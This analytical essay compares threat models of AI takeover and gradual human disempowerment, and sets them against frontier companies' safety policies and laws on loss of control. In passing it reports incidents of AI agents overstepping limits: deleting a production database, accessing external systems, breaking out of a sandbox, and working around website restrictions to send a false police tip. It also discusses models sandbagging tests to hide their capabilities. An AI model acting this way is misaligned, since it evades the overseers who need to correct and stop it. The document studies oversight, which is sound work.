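In Christiano's second failure, training produces "greedy" patterns of behaviour that try to expand their own influence, much as competition does in economies and ecosystems. These patterns can come to dominate a system and cause "sudden breakdowns". This is closer to a takeover because the patterns work against human control, but it doesn't require a single system with a plan, and the influence builds up before anything breaks. The severity of the breakdown depends on how much people rely on the system by then.

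In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) considers a cluster of harms that make one another worse. If disinformation alone did 10 units of harm and cyberattacks on power stations did 20, the two together might do 50, because false reports would send repair crews to the wrong places. Bales is unusual in stating his baseline outright. He assumes that many people and human institutions will go on sharing power in the coming decades, that change will be slow enough for people to engage with, and that no AI agent will pursue its goals without limit.

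In Bales's sense, power in the world has always been divided. Even when the United States was strongest, after the Cold War, other states and companies could still check its power. This doesn't mean that anyone was directing the world as a whole. The catastrophe he describes could happen while humans still held every important office, in which case dividing power among people would not have been enough to protect them.

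### The participation argument

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. They give two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also can't function without people, so they have had to keep people alive, reasonably skilled and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

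| What people supply | What this has pushed institutions to do | What changes if AI supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Firms pay wages and bargain with their staff | Firms can hire AI instead, and a strike stops nothing |
| Taxes | Governments invest in people's skills and give taxpayers a say | Most revenue comes from the profits of AI |
| Soldiers, police and officials | Rulers avoid orders that their own forces might refuse | Machines carry out the orders |
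| Spending | Firms make what people want | People who earn less buy less, and firms turn to other customers |

This dependence is large. Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and that labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. The two figures are connected because most people earn the money they spend by working.

In this argument, AI learns to do what people do, more cheaply or better. Firms and states that insist on human decisions fall behind those that don't, so competition spreads the change even among people who dislike it. Once institutions no longer need people, they have less reason to serve them. People's deliberate ways of steering institutions also weaken, because strikers have no leverage and shoppers have less money. Eventually people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".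 This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can harm people through the same influence on one another that might let the state protect people from the economy, or culture restrain the state. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Help from one system can also create a new dependence. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they now depend for that income on a state that no longer needs them.

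Rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenues and need little tax from their citizens, are the nearest historical test. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which such states become more independent of their people and use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Conversely, they argue that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. These cases fit the argument but don't settle it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so it seems to matter whether a country's institutions or its oil revenue came first. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its ministries, hospitals and army, and AI might end that kind of dependence.

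A harder problem is that being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers, who had very little control over their own lives. People gain influence when they can withhold their participation. Taxpayers, soldiers and free workers can do this to some degree, so the argument is strongest for them.

Kulveit and colleagues note that institutions have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide. They argue that even these institutions relied on humans, so people kept some influence, and institutions that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. Their argument therefore assumes less human control than most takeover scenarios do. It is compatible with the view that ordinary people have never been in charge of the economy, as long as the economy has always depended on them.

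### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may be as well off as before or better off. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even though the economy looks rich.

Suppose people in a country receive 80 of the 100 units of income its economy produces. After automation, the economy produces 2,000 units and people receive 160. Their income has doubled, but their share has fallen from 80% to 8%. If prices stay the same, this is relative disempowerment, and many people would be pleased with it. Now suppose AI companies bid for the same land and energy that people use, and food and housing prices rise fourfold. The 160 units now buy only half as much food and housing as people could afford before automation.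 A measure of living standards that included films and software could still rise if those became almost free.

The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment also applies outside the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In politics, relative disempowerment might mean that elections continue while ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Absolute disempowerment would mean that the state treats people as a nuisance and its laws are too complex for them to follow without a machine's help.

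Whether relative disempowerment counts as a loss of control depends on what is being controlled. The people with 160 units can travel more, retire earlier and see better doctors, so most of them have more control over their own lives. But they have lost much of their say in what the economy is for. They would notice this first when they wanted something in fixed supply, such as a stretch of coast, because others could outbid them.

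Income may also be a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. During the years of rising wages, workers and firms might also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace.

### Whether ownership, votes and law would hold

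Kulveit and colleagues cite two replies to the objection that people don't need to work to have power if they own the machines. Shareholders already live on the labour of others, and a government could give every citizen shares in AI companies. But Beren Millidge argues that owning capital doesn't keep people in power when technology changes fast. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn that people could become too weak to defend their property rights.

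Millidge's example supports only part of the conclusion. The aristocrats lost ground to other humans, but many of their families stayed rich, so their disempowerment was only relative. Absolute disempowerment would also require courts and police to stop enforcing ownership. That could happen, but it is a further assumption, and a reader who doubts it can still accept the rest of the argument. Even if ownership is still enforced, that won't protect people who own almost nothing when automation arrives, unless somebody gives them shares.

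Voting can help a group keep its influence after others stop needing its labour. Most retired people do little paid work, and democracies still spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners live in countries where other people collect the taxes, run the courts and serve in the police, and a government that tried to ignore an election would need many of those people to go along with it. If AI systems did that work instead, the government would no longer need their cooperation. Votes might still count if the AI systems reliably followed the law, but that would depend on who sets their instructions and who can change them.

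*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI could increase people's control. Its reasoning is that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and aligned AI might handle complicated problems much better, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge.

The argument about control is strong if control means setting and achieving goals. A town that lets a good AI system run its flood defences may be more likely to stay dry, which is its goal. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend AI delegates to represent people's interests and keep pace with faster systems. But they worry that people who can't follow what the systems do will need more AI to check those systems, and that good advice to each person doesn't stop people from competing with each other.

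Suppose two rival firms are each deciding whether to keep human oversight. If both keep it, each earns 10. If both drop it, each earns 6, because mistakes spread and customers leave. If only one drops it, that firm earns 12 and the other earns 3. Each firm earns more by dropping oversight whatever its rival does, so an honest and intelligent adviser would recommend it to both, and both would end up with 6. Better advice helps only if it also makes agreements easier to reach and enforce. In the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one reader says the crux is whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. AI diplomats might end an arms race between neighbouring states with a treaty, or they might find new ways to commit to threats before the other side does.

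People are in a strong position to deal with problems that emerge early, while they still staff the government and the economy still needs them. Later they would have to act through institutions that had already become less responsive to them, and a booming economy could hide the need to act until then. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more the limits cost, the stronger the incentive to get around them. The objection and the reply are compatible if the time to act is now, but people would have to agree to pay for protection against a loss that most of them hadn't felt.

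### Three things people could lose

In an earlier paper, *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), Bales separates three forms of disempowerment. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people, where power means the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for its benefit has legitimate power. *Incapacitation* takes away people's capacity to build a good life by cutting them off from food, shelter, friends or meaningful activity. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of whatever influence humans would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation.

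People can be disenfranchised, incapacitated or dominated separately. The people with 160 units and stable prices are largely disenfranchised but can live well. If AI companies price them out of food, they are incapacitated, even though no machine has given them orders. If AI police can make anyone do anything, they dominate the population, even if the shops are full.

Because Bales's definition of disenfranchisement refers to what humans "would otherwise have", it doesn't require that they would fully control their future without a takeover. The definition also applies to humanity as a whole. If one dictator ruled the world with obedient AI, that person would dominate nearly everyone else, but humanity wouldn't be disenfranchised in this sense because a human would still be shaping civilisation.

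Bales also distinguishes having power over people from using it. On one view, people are dominated as soon as AI systems *could* control them illegitimately, even if the systems never do. Bales thinks this kind of domination would follow fairly clearly from a large enough gain in AI power, so he concentrates on whether the systems would use that power. If control is understood as an ability, unused power already matters, because people cannot reliably carry out a plan that someone else can veto at any time.

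Bales concludes that AI takeover could lead to disempowerment in several ways, but that the most radical forms require AI to gain extreme power, and he considers the case for expecting this speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. He wrote about active takeover and set aside the possibility that the world becomes too complex for people to shape. His three terms still fit the slower scenarios, and the last column of the table applies them to those scenarios.

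| Scenario | Holder | Object | Baseline | Threshold | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's takeover | Nearly all of humanity | Power of every general kind | Humans, including their companies and states, as the most powerful agents | Permanent disempowerment | Disenfranchisement, probably with domination |
| Apollo Research's threat map | The developer first, then humans generally | AI research systems, their successors and their effects | The developer's control when its own staff did the research (implied) | None stated | Control of the models, with wider losses if they get out |
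| Christiano's first failure | People who set institutions' aims | Aims that are hard to measure | Some ability to pursue those aims (implied) | No sharp point | Disenfranchisement |
| Christiano's second failure | People who rely on AI-run systems | Those systems | Systems that still do what people need (implied) | Sudden breakdown | Incapacitation, if people depend on what breaks |
| Bales's polycrisis | Many people and human institutions | Humanity's long-term potential | Power divided among humans | Existential catastrophe | Depends on which harms combine |
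| Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment | Humanity | The economy, culture and states | Institutions that need people and serve them fairly well | People can no longer command resources or influence outcomes | Disenfranchisement, then incapacitation |

In a hypothetical country in 2045, AI companies produce nearly everything, citizens live well on a state income, and elected ministers sign laws they don't understand. No AI system has done anything its owner didn't want. By Carlsmith's thresholds, nothing has gone wrong, and on Apollo Research's map, the developers have kept control of their models. But relative disempowerment is far advanced by Kulveit and colleagues' account. An inspector could test the country's AI models, find them all obedient, and miss the disempowerment.

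Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting this kind of loss by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. They acknowledge that many of the systems they want to measure lack an outside reference point. The figures could show a trend, but somebody would still have to choose a baseline year and a threshold for concern.

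The scenarios' probabilities also concern different losses. Carlsmith estimates a more than 10% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in unintended ways. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction, mostly through automated industries that can sustain themselves without people. Critch is more pessimistic, but he and Carlsmith could still agree on how likely AI systems are to seek power in unintended ways.

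## What company safety policies count as control

The companies that build the most capable models have to decide what to do before anyone knows how likely loss of control is. Since 2023, many have published policies that specify which signs of danger would make them add safeguards, delay a release or stop development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies, lists twelve of them. Several companies now name loss of control as a separate risk. But they mostly measure the model's abilities and behaviour, such as how well it does research or how often it lies. They usually don't consider whether people can direct or stop it until they choose safeguards.

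### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind comes close to describing control as an ability. In its September 2025 policy revision, Google DeepMind (2025) described misaligned models that might interfere with "operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down their operations". Here the operators hold control, and the phrase lists the abilities they could lose.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* bases its threshold on the model's reasoning. The threshold is meant to mark the point at which models have "the potential to undermine human control, assuming no additional mitigations were applied". A model reaches the first of two levels if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At that level, the company proposed automatically monitoring the model's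 written reasoning. At the second level that monitoring is no longer enough, and the company was still researching what would be. Google DeepMind called these levels exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The newer version 3.1 also covers misalignment, alongside misuse and the automation of machine-learning research.

The threshold is defined "assuming no additional mitigations," so it depends on whether people would keep control if they added no further protection. A model can therefore cross it even when its operators have added protections that keep them fully able to stop the model.

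The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says the third could "create new challenges for human control of AI systems". A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it speeds up progress so much that, for several months, a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

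Both levels have a clear baseline, the pace of research in 2024, but it doesn't measure how much control anyone had. Pace still matters for control because people need time to check what they have built. Suppose a company spends 20 weeks developing a model and five more on safety tests. If AI cuts development to four weeks, the tests will take longer than development, and the company will be tempted to shorten the tests.

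OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for a model that reaches the High level of self-improvement. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework's second version doesn't yet specify them.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had added separate "research" categories for whether a model can conceal what it can do, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent a shutdown. These are the abilities most directly opposed to human control, and OpenAI studies them but has set no thresholds for them in the framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does have a risk tier for loss of control. It also covers how the company detects, investigates and reports critical safety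 incidents.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. In August 2026 the company tightened its sandboxes and permissions, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and said it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. The pause was at least partly a response to a model's actions, whereas the April 2025 thresholds are based on capabilities.

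### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has moved away from the fixed capability levels it started with. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, describes how the original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 set required safeguards for each capability level. Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 it released a substantially new version, which it presented partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026).

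Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has one part on what the whole industry should do and another on Anthropic's own work. The second part includes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. So when a model becomes more dangerous, the main result is that Anthropic publishes an argument about whether the risk is acceptable. Outsiders can criticise the argument, but it is harder to predict what finding would make the company stop.

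One danger in the February version bears unusually directly on control. It concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have broad access to sensitive assets, and that can work covertly towards a goal well enough to make a later catastrophe much more likely. The first two conditions depend on how people use the model. If one company lets a model run its servers and another uses the same model to tidy up memos, only the first has met them. Checking these conditions comes closer to measuring control than a capability score does, but it leaves out how quickly anyone could take the access away.

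### Meta and xAI

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts by identifying catastrophic outcomes that a model might help bring about in three areas: chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Loss of control is new in this version, and Meta says it is evaluating how models perform when they have greater autonomy. Meta's original 2025 framework called for stopping development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and the company could not reduce the risk enough.

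Starting from outcomes ties a policy to something people care about, but it also sets a high bar for what counts as loss of control. If an agent ignored its operators for a week but no catastrophe could plausibly follow, Meta's approach would give little reason to count the incident. The *Playbook* by Stix and colleagues sets a similar threshold and excludes the deleted database for the same reason.

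xAI, the developer of Grok, tried something more precise. Its 2025 risk policy used MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure to lie contradicts what it otherwise gives as its belief. For loss of control, a model could be deployed only if its rate of dishonesty was below 50%. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls this threshold comically bad and reports what happened to it. A week after publishing the policy, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, whose own documentation gave a rate of 71.9%. The company argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and was meant for agentic coding (writing and running software with little supervision), so the test results were not a serious concern.

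That exemption is hard to defend, since the agent that deleted a production database was a coding agent. But the measure would have been poor even if xAI had kept to it. A model that truthfully stated it would ignore every order to stop would get a perfect score for honesty. Dishonesty can weaken control by giving people false information, but control can also fail in other ways.

By December 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) had two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and described its thresholds as quantitative. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It lists loss of control alongside offensive cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and other risks, and covers harm to public safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.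 The 2026 version includes harm to many more people, but is no clearer about who is supposed to be in control.

In practice, control at all five companies means control by the developer. The policies use the words "human control" and "people", but company staff run the tests, judge whether a model has reached a threshold and choose the response. These measurements don't cover a user who can no longer get a mistake corrected, or a government that can't get a model withdrawn, unless the company decides to check for these cases.

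### Why companies measure capability

The companies watch capabilities because a policy that took effect only after a model had escaped their control would be useless. They look for abilities that a model would need to escape and try to have safeguards ready first. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it tracks a capability when the risk is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable", because these are the risks it most needs to prepare for in advance.

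Capabilities are also easier to measure than control. A company can give a model 500 programming tasks and have a score two days later. To find out whether its staff could stop the same model, it would have to stage an emergency with real permissions and the usual night shift, and the model might recognise the exercise and behave differently.

A model's capabilities put some limit on the danger it poses. A program that can't plan three steps ahead is unlikely to outwit a competent security team. When a model falls well short of a capability threshold, the company has useful evidence about one way it could lose control.

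Capability thresholds can miss control problems because control depends on people as well as the model. One company might have a highly capable model on an isolated computer that any of six engineers can switch off. Another might have a mediocre model that pays the company's suppliers, but the only employee who understood the payment system has retired. Only the first company's model would reach a capability threshold, although the second company is much less able to stop its model. If the second company's model never changes, later capability tests won't reveal the problem either.

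A low score may also understate what a model can do. OpenAI's research categories include concealing capabilities because a model that could recognise a test might deliberately do badly in it. The abilities that make a model hard to control would then also make its capabilities hard to measure, so the early warning would come late when it is most needed.

OpenAI's criteria also leave out much of gradual disempowerment. A slow loss of influence over a country's institutions isn't instantaneous. It may become irremediable, but by the time anyone can show that, it is too late to prepare. The loss also isn't easily "measurable", because few institutions keep the necessary records.

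Company policies do consider people's ability to control a model, but only after the model reaches a threshold that measures something else. The company must then decide whether its safeguards are good enough, which should involve asking what monitors can see and how fast staff can act. OpenAI says its framework sets out how it will confirm internally, and show externally, that safeguards are sufficient. A model below the threshold can run much of a company without the policy requiring anyone to ask how to turn it off.

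### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some policies allow a company to change its safeguards in response to its rivals. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. This clause is narrower than Fortune's (2025) report that the company might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

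In the second version of its policy, from 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer had already passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, because the additional risk from Anthropic would then be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under the February 2026 version, how far Anthropic would delay a dangerous model depended partly on whether it had a significant lead, since a delay by a company that has fallen behind may do little good. The current policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

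All these clauses use a counterfactual baseline, the world if this one company held back and its rivals didn't. Measured against that baseline, Alder's loss in the invented city was 1 point out of 10, because of preemption. The baseline also moves with every release, so small increases in risk can accumulate. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the other developer slows this down, but a company can be more protective than a rival with almost no protection and still be dangerous.

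The "net new" criterion also sets a baseline, because it excludes harms that people could already cause without the AI. Meta's original test, whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, is similar. If the comparison includes other companies' AI, ten models that each offer the same dangerous help can all pass, because none uniquely enables the harm.

The reasoning was built for misuse, where it has some force. If one freely available model already gives a poisoner everything he needs, a second model with the same information adds little. Loss of control is different, because each uncontrolled system can do harm of its own. Suppose a rival's model has a 2% chance per year of escaping its developer's control, and another company's model has a 0.2% chance with full safeguards or 2% without them. If the chances are independent, the risk that at least one escapes is

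1 − (0.98 × 0.998) ≈ 2.2% with the safeguards, and

1 − (0.98 × 0.98) ≈ 4.0% without them.

The second company's safeguards still matter even though its rival is reckless, because dropping them nearly doubles the total risk. That increase should count against any change under OpenAI's own condition about overall risk, so the clause is defensible for loss of control only if OpenAI applies that condition strictly.

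The comparison also doesn't help a hospital that depends on the second company's model. If its staff can't stop the model, they still can't stop it even if another hospital has a worse one.

### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is a conventional safety policy, with separate capability thresholds for advanced autonomy and loss of control, alongside weapons and offensive cyberoperations. In September 2026 the company also published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which instead approaches control by setting out how a model should behave.

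Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct aims to ensure that humans retain meaningful control over superintelligence, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). It applies to the models Microsoft builds itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links the draft to growing concern across the industry. According to THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

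A user might ask an agent to book a restaurant table through a website that blocks automated bookings. The agent could get past the block by pretending to be a person. A capability threshold concerns whether the agent can do this, while Microsoft's draft requires the agent to stop and report that it couldn't book the table. The rule covers routine tasks and models of any ability, and nobody has to show that a catastrophe might follow.

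That is an improvement for judging whether people are in control, because departures from instructions make good early warnings. But even if a model accepts shutdowns, someone has to be watching it, because a perfectly obedient model will still finish a mistake it has begun if nobody stops it.

The draft is also not yet in force. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the company was asking for feedback on its principles, and Microsoft intends a revised version to guide its models from 2027. The code will then work only as well as the models are trained to follow it. Models have often crossed limits that developers told them to respect, so Microsoft will need evidence that its models follow the code even when doing so means failing a task.

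### Limits on capability

In a statement of 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman promised never to surrender humanity's control over its future and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI says its reason for both building AI and limiting it is its belief that AI should maximise human empowerment.

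Shared limits are meant to keep cautious companies from falling behind. In September, after one agent broke out of a training sandbox, OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". If every company had to stop at the same point, none would fall behind by stopping. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty.

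The measure OpenAI favours is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had recommended eight days earlier. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words, or pieces of words, where the model gave the *i*-th word a probability of *p*ᵢ before seeing it,

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*N*)

Suppose a text has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers also use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. A lower loss means better prediction and is unrelated to loss of control.

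*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from better prediction, and that companies could use perplexity as a common yardstick. Pachocki published OpenAI's results to encourage others to do the same. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges: comparing scores across companies, connecting them with evaluations that anyone can act on, accounting for advances outside pretraining (the first stage of training, on a very large body of text), and not knowing how low perplexity can go.

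Larsen and colleagues think that a limit would be good but that other ways of slowing AI would be better. They add that a company could cheat, for example by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and so does badly at predicting ordinary text.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in limiting it. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. It therefore misses much of what makes models capable. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

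One estimate suggests that a cap might at best halve the speed of progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared open-weight reasoning models on an index of general capability. Among models with the same underlying perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Companies under a cap would also presumably put more effort into everything it left free, which would make the 52% too low.

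Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't show how much control a company has. If a company gave the passwords for its payroll system to a model at the agreed capability limit, the model's score would stay the same, but the company would have less control over its payroll. A cap on capability can still help when control is weak, as a speed limit gives a driver with bad brakes a better chance of stopping in time.

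The proposal's condition for moving past a limit is more promising. Constantin reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Pachocki wants companies to wait until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. This condition would measure people's abilities as well as the model's, but a company may be able to monitor a model without being able to intervene in time. So far, the proposal includes a numerical measure for the model, perplexity, but none for human oversight.

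Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same) "without human oversight". This is narrower than keeping humanity in control of its future, and easier to check because it concerns a particular activity at a few companies. An inspector could ask who approved each training run and whether that person understood it. Even an accurately reported perplexity score would not provide this information.

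### Anthropic's October 2026 report

One case shows what the policies would and wouldn't pick up. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A police department that had received a false tip from one of the models complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

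| Policy | Nearest provision | Would it count these actions as a loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Covert sabotage that makes a catastrophe more likely | Probably not, but a risk report could use them as evidence |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Research on evading safeguards | No, because this category has no threshold |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Response to critical safety incidents | Only if OpenAI judged them serious enough |
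| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Reasoning that could undermine human control | No, unless they revealed that ability |
| Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Catastrophic outcomes | Almost certainly not |
| xAI's 2025 risk policy | Dishonesty rate on a test | No, because incidents don't affect the test score |
| Microsoft's draft code | Failing a task rather than working around rules | It would count them as breaches, whatever the harm |

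The answers for the other companies are hypothetical, since the models were Anthropic's. Most are negative because the policies' criteria concern catastrophic potential, and an unwanted form on a public website has very little. The high threshold is reasonable, since one low enough to halt development over every misdirected form would produce too many false alarms.

Microsoft's draft gives the clearest result, but a breach of the rules isn't the same as a loss of control. The models left their authorised scope, but whether Anthropic lost control of them depends on whether its staff could have stopped them within a reasonable time. There is no sign that anyone tried and failed. When the company did act, it cut off internet access, which was entirely within its power.

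The two-month delay is more troubling than the workarounds because staff can't stop an action they don't know about. During those two months, the off switch was no help with the false tip. The sensing part of the control loop had failed, although intervention still worked. None of the capability thresholds would have detected this, because the failure was in Anthropic's monitoring and a weaker model could have gone unnoticed just as long.

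The police had even less control. They hadn't agreed to take part in an evaluation and couldn't switch off a model on someone else's computers. They could only recognise a bad tip when it arrived. Because the evaluation had internet access, they lost a little control over what reached their investigators, and no company's policy sets a threshold for that kind of loss.

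## What laws and official codes count as control

Legislators could set a threshold for the kind of control that the police department lost and stop companies from judging their own cases. To do that, they need wording precise enough for an official or a judge to apply.

Five texts show the progress of laws and official codes so far. The EU AI Act of 2024 is the broadest. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, describes one way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the Act. In the United States, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* place duties on frontier developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require the Department of Energy to test advanced models.

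| Text | Operative words | Holder | Baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | People who oversee a high-risk system | None | "Effectively", with no figure |
| Code of Practice | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | "Humans" | An earlier ability, implied by "losing" | "Reliably", with no figure |
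| SB 53 and RAISE Act, catastrophic risk | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Developer or user | None for control | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, incident reports | "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Not stated | None | One injury |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", or any of six alternatives | Designers or operators | What they instructed or intended | Almost any departure |

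### Recital 110 and Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Recital 110 of the AI Act lists risks from general-purpose models, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This wording treats control as a matter of a model's goals and doesn't specify whose intent counts. As a recital, it explains the law's purpose but imposes no duties.

Article 14 is more concrete. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse a result, and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. These abilities cover sensing, decision-making and intervention, the three steps of the control loop.

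Article 14 also deals with passive loss, which the other texts largely leave out. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank whose staff had forgotten how to judge a loan would arguably breach Article 26 even if its override button worked. But Article 14 gives control only to the bank's staff, not to the loan applicant, and it sets no time limit for stopping the system.

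### "Reliably" in the Code of Practice

The Code covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Code cites Recital 110 but, unlike the recital, treats control as an ability that people have. Misalignment is one possible cause of losing that ability, alongside deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

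The word "or" makes the definition ambiguous. Suppose engineers can shut a model down but can't reliably direct it, because it sometimes ignores instructions about the length of a report. If losing any one of the three abilities counts as losing control, they have lost it, and so has nearly everyone who uses a language model. If people must lose all three, the engineers keep control as long as they can shut the model down. The Code's rules of interpretation say that readers should settle such doubts by considering how probable and how severe the harm is. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is therefore unlikely to treat an overlong report as a systemic risk.

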